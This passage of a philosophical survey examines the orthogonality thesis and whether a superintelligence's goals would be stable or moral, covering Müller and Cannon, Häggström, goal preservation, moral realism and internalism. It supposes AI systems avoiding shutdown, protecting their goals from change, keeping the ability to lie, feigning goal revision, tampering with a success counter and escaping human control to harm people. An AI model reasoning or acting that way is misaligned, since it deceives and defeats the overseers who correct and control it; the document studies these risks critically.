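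| A kind act | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| A slightly less kind act that makes the agent much kinder later | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| A cruel act that makes the agent much kinder later | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent will accept a slightly less kind act for the sake of the future but won't commit the cruelty, however much kindness would result. So at least one account of good character can be expressed as something to maximise, provided the agent values its own acts as well as their results. The formula doesn't specify how to judge whether an act is kind, though. A commenter on the online essay *Aligning to virtues* asks "Kind to who?", and adds that an agent could feel duty towards the worst person or system as well as the best. The approach in The Gradient would leave such questions to the judgement people develop within a practice. A reader replying to *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, from the same magazine,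 objects that this imposes human standards on machines from outside.

The argument can cover constraints and character as well as goals if it concludes that a capable agent's morality depends on all three. Constraints are easy to include, because a designer can add or remove a ban on lying without changing how well the machine predicts and plans. Character is harder, because kindness requires some ability to notice what other people need, so a very unintelligent agent couldn't be very kind. But a skilled torturer also notices what people need, so this ability isn't enough to make an agent kind.

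*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* argues that Hume's point that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do seems strong when applied to an agent's final goal, but weak when applied to how the agent pursues it. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might still have to keep its promises for years if it depended on suppliers who could sell to someone else.

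## The view that general intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Bostrom limits his thesis to instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to whatever goals an agent has. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this limit undermines the standard case that AI could wipe out humanity. They hold that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that a machine with general intelligence could also ask whether its goals were worth pursuing.

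### One word in two senses

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument as follows, with g marking general intelligence and i marking instrumental intelligence:

1. Superintelligent (g) AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence (i) can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent (g, i) AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises on these readings. People who expect machines to escape control usually imagine a mind with the same abilities as a human's, only more of them, as in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But Bostrom's thesis is only about instrumental reasoning, so the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through and doesn't prove its conclusion. In the same way, feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, but it doesn't follow that feathers can't be dark.

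Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because the thesis would then cover only the part of the mind that plans, and the machine's goals might still depend on the rest of it.

Someone could repair the argument by using "intelligence" in one sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the thesis says that a machine with every human ability, including the ability to reflect on goals, could have more or less any goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe because people revise their goals. A woman whose parents taught her to spend her life counting grains of sand could come to think this was a waste of time. We also assume something like this ability when we hold people responsible, since we blame them for an act partly because they could have responded to the moral reasons against it.

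Müller and Cannon add that the thesis, on this reading, denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. This overstates the thesis, which is about which goals an intelligent agent can have. An agent might reflect on its goal often and still keep it.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to explain how a mere planner could become dangerous. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it threatens no one because it has no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon discuss an example from Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on the drives of AI systems. A chess computer with the goal of maximising its performance calculates that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and nobody able to switch it off. To reach that conclusion, it has to step outside what they call the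 frame of chess, the set of things relevant to the problem at hand. People do this easily. An adult playing against a young child may decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that only a machine with the general's kind of intelligence could threaten humanity. But they ask why a machine that can see that the electricity supply matters to chess would never see that its goal is worth questioning, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary".

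Their own examples suggest that someone might distinguish looking beyond an immediate task from questioning a final goal. The general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, and in the story she never asks whether the war is worth winning. Omohundro's computer thinks about electricity because electricity helps it win at chess. Even the adult who loses on purpose may have wanted a pleasant afternoon, with winning only as a means to it. Each agent looks beyond its task for the sake of something it already wants, so a machine could do a great deal of this without questioning its final goal.

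### Thoughts that a Go-playing machine could have

To show how odd the line looks to them, Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved AlphaGo. They list thoughts that the risk argument supposes such a machine to have and thoughts that the argument seems to rule out. These are some of them, slightly reworded:

| Thoughts the machine is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed to lack |
|---|---|
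| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| Dominating the world would help me achieve my goals. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| I should kill all humans, since that improves my chances. | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. |
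| | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. |
| | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a thought can be accessible to a machine in two ways. The machine may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider anything a human can, including every thought in the table. But a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept some thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because part of intelligence is avoiding false beliefs.

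Häggström argues that a machine whose only goal is to win at Go might reject some of the moral thoughts for the same reason. To such a machine, "negative utility" means fewer wins, and "other things being equal" means that the number of wins stays the same. Killing everybody would therefore have a utility of exactly zero, and a very intelligent machine would not mistakenly call it negative.

Häggström's reply works better for some of the thoughts than for others. It is largely a matter of fact that world domination may cause suffering, and a superintelligence would surely know it. Häggström can agree, because he thinks a machine might accept such a fact and not care about it. Whether keeping a promise is "better" depends on what "better" means. Häggström ties its meaning to the machine's own goal, while Müller and Cannon seem to use it in a sense that doesn't depend on anybody's goals. Häggström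 grants that most of his reply would fail if there were moral truths of that kind and a machine were bound to discover and obey them.

### Four ways a bad goal might persist

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a machine with general intelligence might go on pursuing a bad goal. They think that all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström answers each:

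- **The machine can't reflect on its goals.** He rejects this, because a superintelligence by definition has the abilities that humans have.
- **It can reflect on them but wouldn't.** He thinks that a superintelligence would often reflect on its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of intelligence. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question. People seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it more still, but he calls this a wild extrapolation and says that the answer may depend on the machine's design.
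- **It would reflect on them but never revise them.** He thinks this is nearly right. It could change its final goal, but would rarely or never do so except in special situations that involve other agents.
- **It would revise them but not act on the new ones.** He rejects this too, because AI theorists use "goal" for whatever a machine acts to achieve. A machine that carried on exactly as before would not have changed its goal.

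A smoker may sincerely conclude that he should stop and then light another cigarette. In Häggström's usage, the smoker still has the goal of smoking, so he has reflected on his goal without revising it. A machine might similarly conclude that its goal was bad and keep it anyway.

Both sides agree that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but they disagree about what would happen next. The human evidence gives Müller and Cannon only limited support, because it shows that a mind with general intelligence can revise its goals, while the risk argument requires only that a mind that wouldn't do so is possible. People also differ in whether they change their goals after reflection. One monk examines his vows every year and eventually leaves the monastery, while another examines his just as carefully and keeps renewing them for the rest of his life.

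### Goal stability

Häggström expects revision to be rare because of goal stability, an agent's tendency to keep its final goals. He imagines a superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and begins to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It might reason like this:

1. To choose between the goals, it needs a criterion, some standard that makes one goal better than the other.
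2. It has not changed its goal yet, so its criterion is still the number of paperclips.
3. It predicts how many paperclips there will be if it keeps its goal and how many if it switches.
4. It chooses the option with more paperclips.

Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips expects to make 1,000 if it keeps that goal and 10 if it switches to another. It keeps its goal because that produces more paperclips. It would keep it even if switching also saved every rainforest on Earth, because rainforests don't count towards its present goal.

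Omohundro made this argument informally in 2008. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for situations where it fails. They conclude that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function.

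To see why both conditions matter, suppose that the paperclip machine could give itself a much easier goal, such as having as many grains of dust as possible, and that a million grains already exist.

| How the machine judges the future | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches to dust | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts the effects of switching and counts paperclips | 1,000 | 10 | Keep |
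| It predicts the effects of switching but scores each future by the goal it will have then | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Switch |
| It counts paperclips but assumes that it would go on making them either way | 1,000 | 1,000 | Either |

Only the kind of machine in the top row reliably protects its goal. "Harmless" here means that the machine will keep its original goal, which is desirable only if that goal was good.

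Müller and Cannon foresaw that someone might reply that choosing between two goals always requires a further goal, so nobody can really reason about which goals are best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), some philosophers defend a related view, that practical rationality consists entirely of choosing suitable means to one's ends. Müller and Cannon answer that anyone who relies on the idea that all goals are equally good should state and defend it. They add that such a person could call human extinction a risk only by their own ethics, and could not discuss the matter with someone whose ethics differed. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he doubts that there are moral truths and still discusses ethical positions almost daily.

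A machine's goals can be stable even if some goals are better than others, because stability depends on how the machine makes its choices. A machine that compares goals only by counting paperclips will not learn from the comparison that preserving ecosystems is the better goal, even if it is.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In a more recent challenge, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she leaves it half-painted. They argue that she is never irrational, because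 she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and knows that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. This seems right if she wants the wall to be blue, since it will be half-painted whether or not she still cares. The paper's challenge is more plausible for desires that matter to people only while they have them. In another example from the discussion, Ronya aims to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Few people would think she had let herself down.

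Southan claims only that it would not be instrumentally irrational for machines to abandon their goals, not that they will. Another participant argues that developers are nevertheless likely to build machines that judge the future by the values the machines have now, because people roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that don't. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that it is a narrower claim than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted. They hoped to predict the behaviour of almost any superintelligence, including one very unlike humans or present-day AI. If Southan is right, we can't infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it will protect its goals, because we also need to know something about how it evaluates the future.

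### When changing a goal serves the old one

Even a machine that judges everything by its present goal will sometimes have a reason to change that goal. Häggström describes a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful machine, which wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's code. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser expects more paperclips if it agrees, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the result may differ under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial account of rational choice, because an agent that follows it might refuse in order to make itself a poor target for blackmail.

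Häggström had already explored such cases with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, which separates a strong version of the thesis, about any given environment, from a weak one, about at least one environment. They suggest that three conditions will usually hold when a machine wants to change its goal: it expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see its goal.

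Promises are a simple case. Suppose a machine will end up with 100 paperclips if Alice cooperates with it and 10 if she doesn't. It promises her a reward that would reduce its total by 20 paperclips. Once she has cooperated, it can have 100 paperclips if it breaks the promise and only 80 if it keeps it. Alice foresees this and doesn't cooperate, so the machine gets 10. Now suppose it visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 50 paperclips. Breaking the promise would then score 50 and keeping it 80. Alice can now trust the machine, so she cooperates and it ends up with 80 paperclips, which is 70 better even by its original goal.

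The same reasoning can favour much less pleasant changes. A machine might make itself want revenge, so that others believe its threats. In a negotiation over $100, it might make itself hate any share below $80, so that the other side gives way. If both sides did this, neither would get anything.

A highly capable machine might also have a reason to stay able to lie. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it is facing. Suppose the machine loses 10 points if the fields are raided and 100 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows that the machine can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids the fields, so the machine loses 10. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will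 announce its strength whenever the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The machine then loses the castle half the time, for an average loss of 50.

A series of sensible changes can even defeat the machine's original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and to win each other's trust they both come to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Later they meet a powerful third machine whose goal is to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. They agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of all the paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now aims to eliminate paperclips, although each change looked like an improvement when it made it. It could have guarded against this by committing from the start to refuse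 any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. Its allies would also want its goal to be hard to change, because a thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust a machine that has just started to value thumbtacks and could easily stop.

How much a machine changes its goal would depend on its rivals. If it is far more powerful than everyone else, it has no need to please them, and the three authors say the full thesis then applies. If it has a few strong rivals, it will probably make some changes. If many equally advanced machines compete for scarce resources, and any that falls slightly behind is destroyed, each may have to give up almost all of its original goal for one that makes others treat it well.

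These exceptions support Müller and Cannon less than they seem to. The machine changes its goal because doing so serves the old goal, without evaluating whether the old goal was worth having. It would usually do better by only pretending to change, so other agents would look for evidence that is hard to fake. The pressure to change also disappears when no one can stop the machine, which is the case that worries people most.

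### Agents without one clear goal

The argument for goal stability is most convincing for an agent with a single, well-defined final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow outlook, see that ecosystems are worth more by some deeper standard, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its final goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, then pursuing that instead.

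He later admitted that there is "a bit of circularity" in this answer. The answer assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he was defending. It also makes the theory hard to test, because whenever a machine changes its goal on reflection, a defender can say that the earlier goal was not really final. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström treat another case in the same way. If a machine finds that it can tamper with the internal counter that measures its success, and does so, they conclude that it only ever wanted a high number on the counter. That may be true of some machines, but this reasoning can identify a machine's final goal only after the machine has acted.

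Real machines may also not behave as the theory describes. The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that a machine could avoid every goal-changing action only if it predicted the effects of its actions perfectly. No machine can, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. So a machine might change its goal by accident. It also might not always choose the action with the highest expected score. A system short of time may settle for an action that is good enough, and a cautious one may prefer a small but safe gain. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state that the machine either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paperclips, and the machine need not have a final goal.

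Dennis was commenting on *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), in which the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. As Dennis describes his account, values guide such changes. She considers one way of building this, in which a higher-level function, such as serving humanity, sets the machine's current goal. The machine makes paperclips until there are enough and then moves on to something more useful. Häggström could reply that serving humanity was its final goal all along. Dennis expects Totschnig to object to this design for much the same reason, since the machine still couldn't change the higher-level function.

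People are the clearest example of agents that don't fit the theory. Müller and Cannon note that we often reflect on our goals when two of them conflict. Suppose a surgeon wants to be the best in her field and also a good mother, and finds that she can't be both. She has no formula for how many hours of research are worth one school play. She may try one arrangement for a year, regret it, and end up caring less about her reputation. She hasn't judged the two goals by a third, more basic one, or at least not by one she could name.

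Häggström agrees that people change their goals, but he takes this as a sign of confusion rather than of greater intelligence. In his view, we don't know what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try out different aims until one suits us, and other people can easily influence us. He says an addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin is among the best human approximations to a paperclip maximiser. He may be right about why people change their goals, but this doesn't show that a superintelligence would have clearer goals than we do. If it got its goals from training, it might have conflicting aims too.

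Häggström's point about needing a criterion still partly applies here. When the surgeon changes her mind, she relies on other things she cares about, such as her daughter's happiness and her own self-respect. A machine with mixed aims would likewise have to rely on its other aims. Suppose training leaves a machine with a desire to give accurate answers and a stronger desire for its users' approval. On reflection, it might decide that accuracy was making approval harder to get and stop caring about accuracy. So a machine with unclear goals may well revise them, but whether they get better depends on what else it cares about.

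Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves through the space of all possible goals and might never settle. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If every superintelligence would discover and follow one true morality, it could come to rest in only one place. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of end points, and where a machine ended up would depend on where it started, much as rain that falls on opposite sides of a mountain range may flow into different seas. Developers would then have less choice over a machine's goals than the thesis suggests. They would have to find out which end points were good and make sure that the machine started with a goal that would lead to one of them.

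Competition between machines might push many of them towards the same goal, one suited to survival, but that goal would not necessarily be good for people. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore requires some reason to expect a superintelligence's revised goals to be safe for humans, as well as the claim that it would revise them. They do not give such a reason. They even say that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction ethically the best outcome, though they don't advocate that view.

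### The argument without the word "intelligence"

One way to test the charge that "intelligence" is ambiguous is to make the argument without the word. Muehlhauser and Helm had already done this in 2012, for other reasons. They noted that people associate intelligence with good qualities, such as being careful and reliable, and so tend to assume that a more intelligent machine would have more of them. They therefore wrote about a "machine superoptimizer", which is very good at achieving its goals. That description doesn't imply that the machine would be honest, would decide at some point that it had made enough paperclips, or would listen to moral arguments. They add that it need not be conscious.

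With "optimisation power" in place of "intelligence", the risk argument becomes:

1. A machine with so much optimisation power that humans couldn't control it is a realistic prospect.
2. Any level of optimisation power can go with more or less any final goal.
3. So a machine that humans couldn't control might have a goal that leads it to destroy them.

The argument now uses its main term in the same sense throughout, so Müller and Cannon can't object that it equivocates, though they can still doubt its premises.

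A machine may not be able to become so powerful without the ability to judge goals. Müller and Cannon grant that an instrumental superintelligence is possible, but they suspect that such advanced planning would require understanding other agents, including how they reflect on ethics. This is plausible, since to outwit people, a machine would have to predict what they would find outrageous. But it could predict a moral judgement without agreeing with it, just as a campaign manager can know how the other party's voters will judge a policy without sharing their view.

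The thesis might also be false of very powerful machines. Perhaps any machine that could understand enough of the world to escape human control would also start to question its goals and replace the bad ones. This is a claim about how minds develop, not about what the word "intelligence" means. Müller and Cannon's question about where the machine's realisations would stop is best understood as suggesting something like this.

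The restated argument also depends little on whether the machine counts as intelligent. A machine that is better than people at science, strategy and persuasion but never questions its final goal would lack general intelligence on Müller and Cannon's definition, but it might still be impossible to stop. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly, though they don't regard this as a danger from superintelligence. They also say that they may be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

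The objection would be much stronger if there were a reason to think that reflection leads machines towards good goals. Some philosophers think there is, because they believe there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey.

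## The view that a superintelligence would discover moral truth and act on it

If there are moral truths, a machine that surpassed every human scientist might discover them and give up any goal that conflicted with them. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls this "natural alignment" and argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to hold the same values. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow the true values even if its designers didn't want it to. But the paper also points out that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. A machine could therefore discover a moral law and still break it.

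### The three premises

Häggström examined this challenge to his own view in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and again in his reply to Müller and Cannon. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them (moral realism).
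2. A capable enough reasoner can know these truths (the denial of moral scepticism).
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has a motive to do it (moral internalism).
4. So a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and have a motive to do it.

Häggström calls the combined premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He calls the premise about knowledge "moral cognitivism", though philosophers usually use that term for the view that moral judgements can be true or false.

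The argument fails if any of the premises is false. If moral realism is false, there is no moral truth for the machine to discover, only standards that people have adopted. Häggström's Go-playing machine could easily work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, for example, but it would have no reason to care.

Moral truths might also exist but be impossible to know. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, but no amount of intelligence will recover that number. If moral truth were like that, a superintelligence might keep making paperclips, or it might sincerely follow a false morality.

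If internalism is false, the machine might know every moral truth without being motivated to act on it, just as an atheist scholar can know exactly which foods a religion forbids and still eat them. Dung says a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no goal except making paperclips. He thinks people overlook this when they argue that a superintelligence would be good at moral reasoning because it would be good at reasoning in general.

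People seem to revise their final goals when they reflect on them, but Dung offers a possible explanation of why a machine might not. Human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and nobody stops wanting to breathe because of an argument. A hunger striker overrides the desire for food but still feels hungry. This explanation makes people more like the paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't fit very well with how some people come to care about strangers or animals for their own sake.

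### How many philosophers accept the premises?

Dung describes the premises as reasonably popular, citing the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study what morality is and whether anyone can know about it, 65.35% accept or lean towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41.18% accept or lean towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, which according to Dung plays only a minor role in current debates.

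Philosophers in general are about as divided over motivation as the specialists are. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* (2020) reports 41.01% for internalism and 39.33% for externalism among 1,429 respondents. When philosophers who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough are also counted, internalism fell from 34.91% in 2009 to 29.63% in 2020, and externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%.

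The argument needs both realism and internalism. The figures Dung cites don't show exactly how many metaethicists accept both, but they place the share between 6.5% and 41.2%. The upper limit assumes that all internalists, who make up 41.2%, are also realists. The lower limit assumes that all of the 34.65% who do not accept realism are internalists, which leaves 6.53% who accept both views. If the two views were unrelated, the share would be about 27%. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, in which case the share is lower than 27%.

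It is difficult to explain both how a superintelligence would discover moral truth and why it would act on it. The simplest explanation of why moral judgements motivate people is that the judgements express desires, so someone who sincerely says "stealing is wrong" is already against stealing. But if a moral judgement only expresses a desire, it's hard to see how it could report a truth that any intelligent mind would discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), moral motivation is most puzzling for those who think moral judgements are beliefs, because the link between a belief and a motive is uncertain.

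None of these figures is the probability that the argument is sound. If 41 out of 100 jurors think a defendant is guilty, there isn't necessarily a 41% chance that he is, because the jurors all heard the same witnesses and may all have made the same mistake. People who already believe in moral truths may also be more likely to make a career of studying them. The 41.18% includes anyone who leans towards internalism, and "internalism" covers several views, most of them too weak to support the argument.

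### How strong would the motive have to be?

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least a minimal motivation to act on it. That motivation might be too weak to change what a machine does. Suppose a machine judges that it ought to spare a forest, and this judgement gives sparing the forest a value of 1 point. If the paperclips it could make by clearing the land are worth 100 points, it will cut down the trees. The moral motive would matter only when little else was at stake, for example if the machine could make just as many paperclips on empty land.

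Häggström's version of the premise is therefore much stronger. On his version, knowing the true morality compels an intelligent agent to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea in Plato, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie understood him. On this reading, Plato thought the philosopher-kings of his ideal city could have unchecked power because their education would have given them knowledge of the Good, and that knowledge alone would make them pursue it, whatever their other inclinations. Moral knowledge would need to have the same effect on a superintelligence that nobody could control.

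Mackie agreed that objective values must have this power over anyone who knew them, and concluded that no such values exist because they would be unlike anything else in the world. Realists reply that moral truths need not have this power, since a person might grasp one and fail to act on it through weakness of will. This reply defends moral realism against Mackie's argument, but it doesn't support the hope that moral truth will restrain a superintelligence. The encyclopedia reports that contemporary philosophers, apparently without exception, reject the idea that moral motivation is ordinarily overriding.

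Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. They hold that such people have a motive to do whatever they sincerely judge they ought to do. The limit is meant to handle apparent counterexamples. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as evidence that someone can make a sincere moral judgement without any motive to act on it. If a severely depressed man knows he ought to answer his daughter's letters but feels no urge to, an internalist can say that he would feel one if he were well.

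As Dung points out, a superintelligence might not meet the condition. We have no reason to expect a machine to be psychologically normal by human standards. It seems more likely to be practically rational, but that depends on what "rational" means. If it means being good at planning, a rational machine could plan well for making paperclips without caring about the people in its way. If it includes caring about the right things, then assuming the machine is rational assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

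### Someone who knows right from wrong and doesn't care

Dung thinks the argument fails even if the unconditional form of internalism is true and the moral motive would be strong enough. His reply relies on a figure philosophers call the amoralist. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on the duty to help the poor and gives her students sensible advice about their dilemmas, but never feels any urge to do what she says people ought to do.

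Externalists say that a person who judges that she ought to help the poor, but has no motive to do it, would refute internalism. Strong internalists usually accept that someone could say she ought to help and have no motive to, but they deny that she would be sincerely making a moral judgement. On one account, which goes back to R. M. Hare, she uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call a duty. On another, she isn't fully competent with moral words.

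Internalism, as Dung understands it, is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of what will happen inside a mind that learns a lot about morality. Similarly, the rule that no bachelor is married doesn't prevent a bachelor from marrying. It only means that he stops being a bachelor when he does. Internalism is compatible with a superintelligence saying that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turning everybody into paperclips. It implies only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

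A realist can answer that this reply conflicts with the premise that a superintelligence should know any truth an ordinary human knows. If the machine in Dung's example never sincerely judged that killing is wrong, it presumably didn't believe it, and nobody can know something without believing it. The machine would then lack knowledge that ordinary humans have, so it wouldn't be a superintelligence.

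Dung responds that, on internalist accounts, the amoralist's failure has nothing to do with her intelligence. Her lack of motive is the internalists' only reason for denying that her judgements are sincere, and they need not have found anything she fails to understand. For the internalist answer to work, a realist has to show that she lacks the motive because she lacks knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John McDowell and Margaret Little the view that a virtuous person has, beyond correct moral beliefs, a complete conception of the situation, informed by an understanding of how to live, and that this conception reliably moves her to act. Suppose two people at a party notice a shy guest standing alone. Both could explain why he is unhappy, but only one of them sees his unhappiness as a reason to go over and talk to him. On this view, the other person has missed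 something about the situation, so his failure to act is a failure of understanding.

This is probably the best answer a realist can give. If it is right, every amoral machine lacks a kind of understanding that good people have. But such a machine might still have all the understanding it needs to gain power. The man who leaves the shy guest alone might predict what the guest will say next as accurately as the woman who goes over to the guest. Bostrom's thesis allows for a machine with the same defect as the man, and people would have reason to fear it whether or not it counted as a superintelligence.

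### Can reason criticise a final goal?

Even if internalism is false, a superintelligence might be moral because rationality itself favours some goals over others. *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay published by Oxford University Press, contrasts this idea with the view of Hume's followers that desires are beyond rational criticism. It describes followers of Immanuel Kant as believing that some things are worth wanting and others are not, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge.

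The contrast is a little too simple. A reader of the essay objects that Hume never denied that knowledge can change a desire. Someone who wants a glass of gin will stop wanting it if she learns that it contains petrol. But she gives up the drink because it no longer serves something else she wants, such as a pleasant evening. The dispute that matters for AI is whether reason alone could make a machine give up a final goal. If it could, a more intelligent machine might also be more moral, provided that intelligence brings this kind of rationality with it. Several writers have tried to show how this could happen.

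### From a vague goal to everyone's goals

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) starts from the fact that most goals are vague. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible has to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it's only 20 nanometres long and can't hold paper. It also has to decide whether something is still a paperclip if nobody will ever use it, because the machine has already turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is.

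The difficulty with learning a final goal is that the machine needs a standard for judging any change, as in Häggström's argument for goal stability, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. The machine looks for a version of its goal that fits with everything else it believes and wants. If the goal both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres, for instance, one of those requirements has to change. People seem to do this too. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, one could say that he has found better means to happiness, or that he has worked out what happiness is, and Petersen sees no sharp line between the two.

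Petersen then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen says she is irrational even as a planner by Bostrom's own standards, because an agent is supposed to protect its goals from being changed later.

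A computer program can copy or redesign itself, so there may be no real difference between its future self and a separate descendant with the same goal. Petersen thinks this continuity also extends back to the machine's human designers, because the machine can see that they directed it towards their goals, just as it directs its successors towards its own. To find out what its goal is, it would try to work out what they wanted, which was useful paperclips. If the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on the boss of an office supply store, the machine would see that she too had inherited her aims from others, and that no sharp line separates her goals from other people's. It would end up trying to reconcile the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

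An obvious objection is that an agent can be coherent and evil. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula with consistent goals, all aimed at causing as much suffering as possible. Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, which is why he adds the claims about blurred boundaries between agents. The weakest of these is the one that reaches back from the machine to its designers. A machine has a reason to care about its successors' goals because they will carry on its work, but it has no comparable reason to carry on the work of its predecessors. Many people, for example, know that natural selection favoured sexual desire because it leads to children, yet they use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood what they want.

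Petersen also concedes that his argument doesn't apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to write down in full, such as making clips from a specified alloy in an exactly specified shape. If a machine like that could become superintelligent, he says, we would be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, partly because so many claims have to be true together. For example, six independent claims would each need a probability of about 82% to have a 30% chance of all being true.

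### Feeling what others feel

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce starts from the premise that no mind understands the world completely unless it understands what other minds feel. He compares this understanding to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch themselves. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence, he argues, would have a far more powerful version of this ability. It would know your thoughts and feelings firsthand, better than you do. It couldn't wantonly hurt you, because it would feel your pain as its own.

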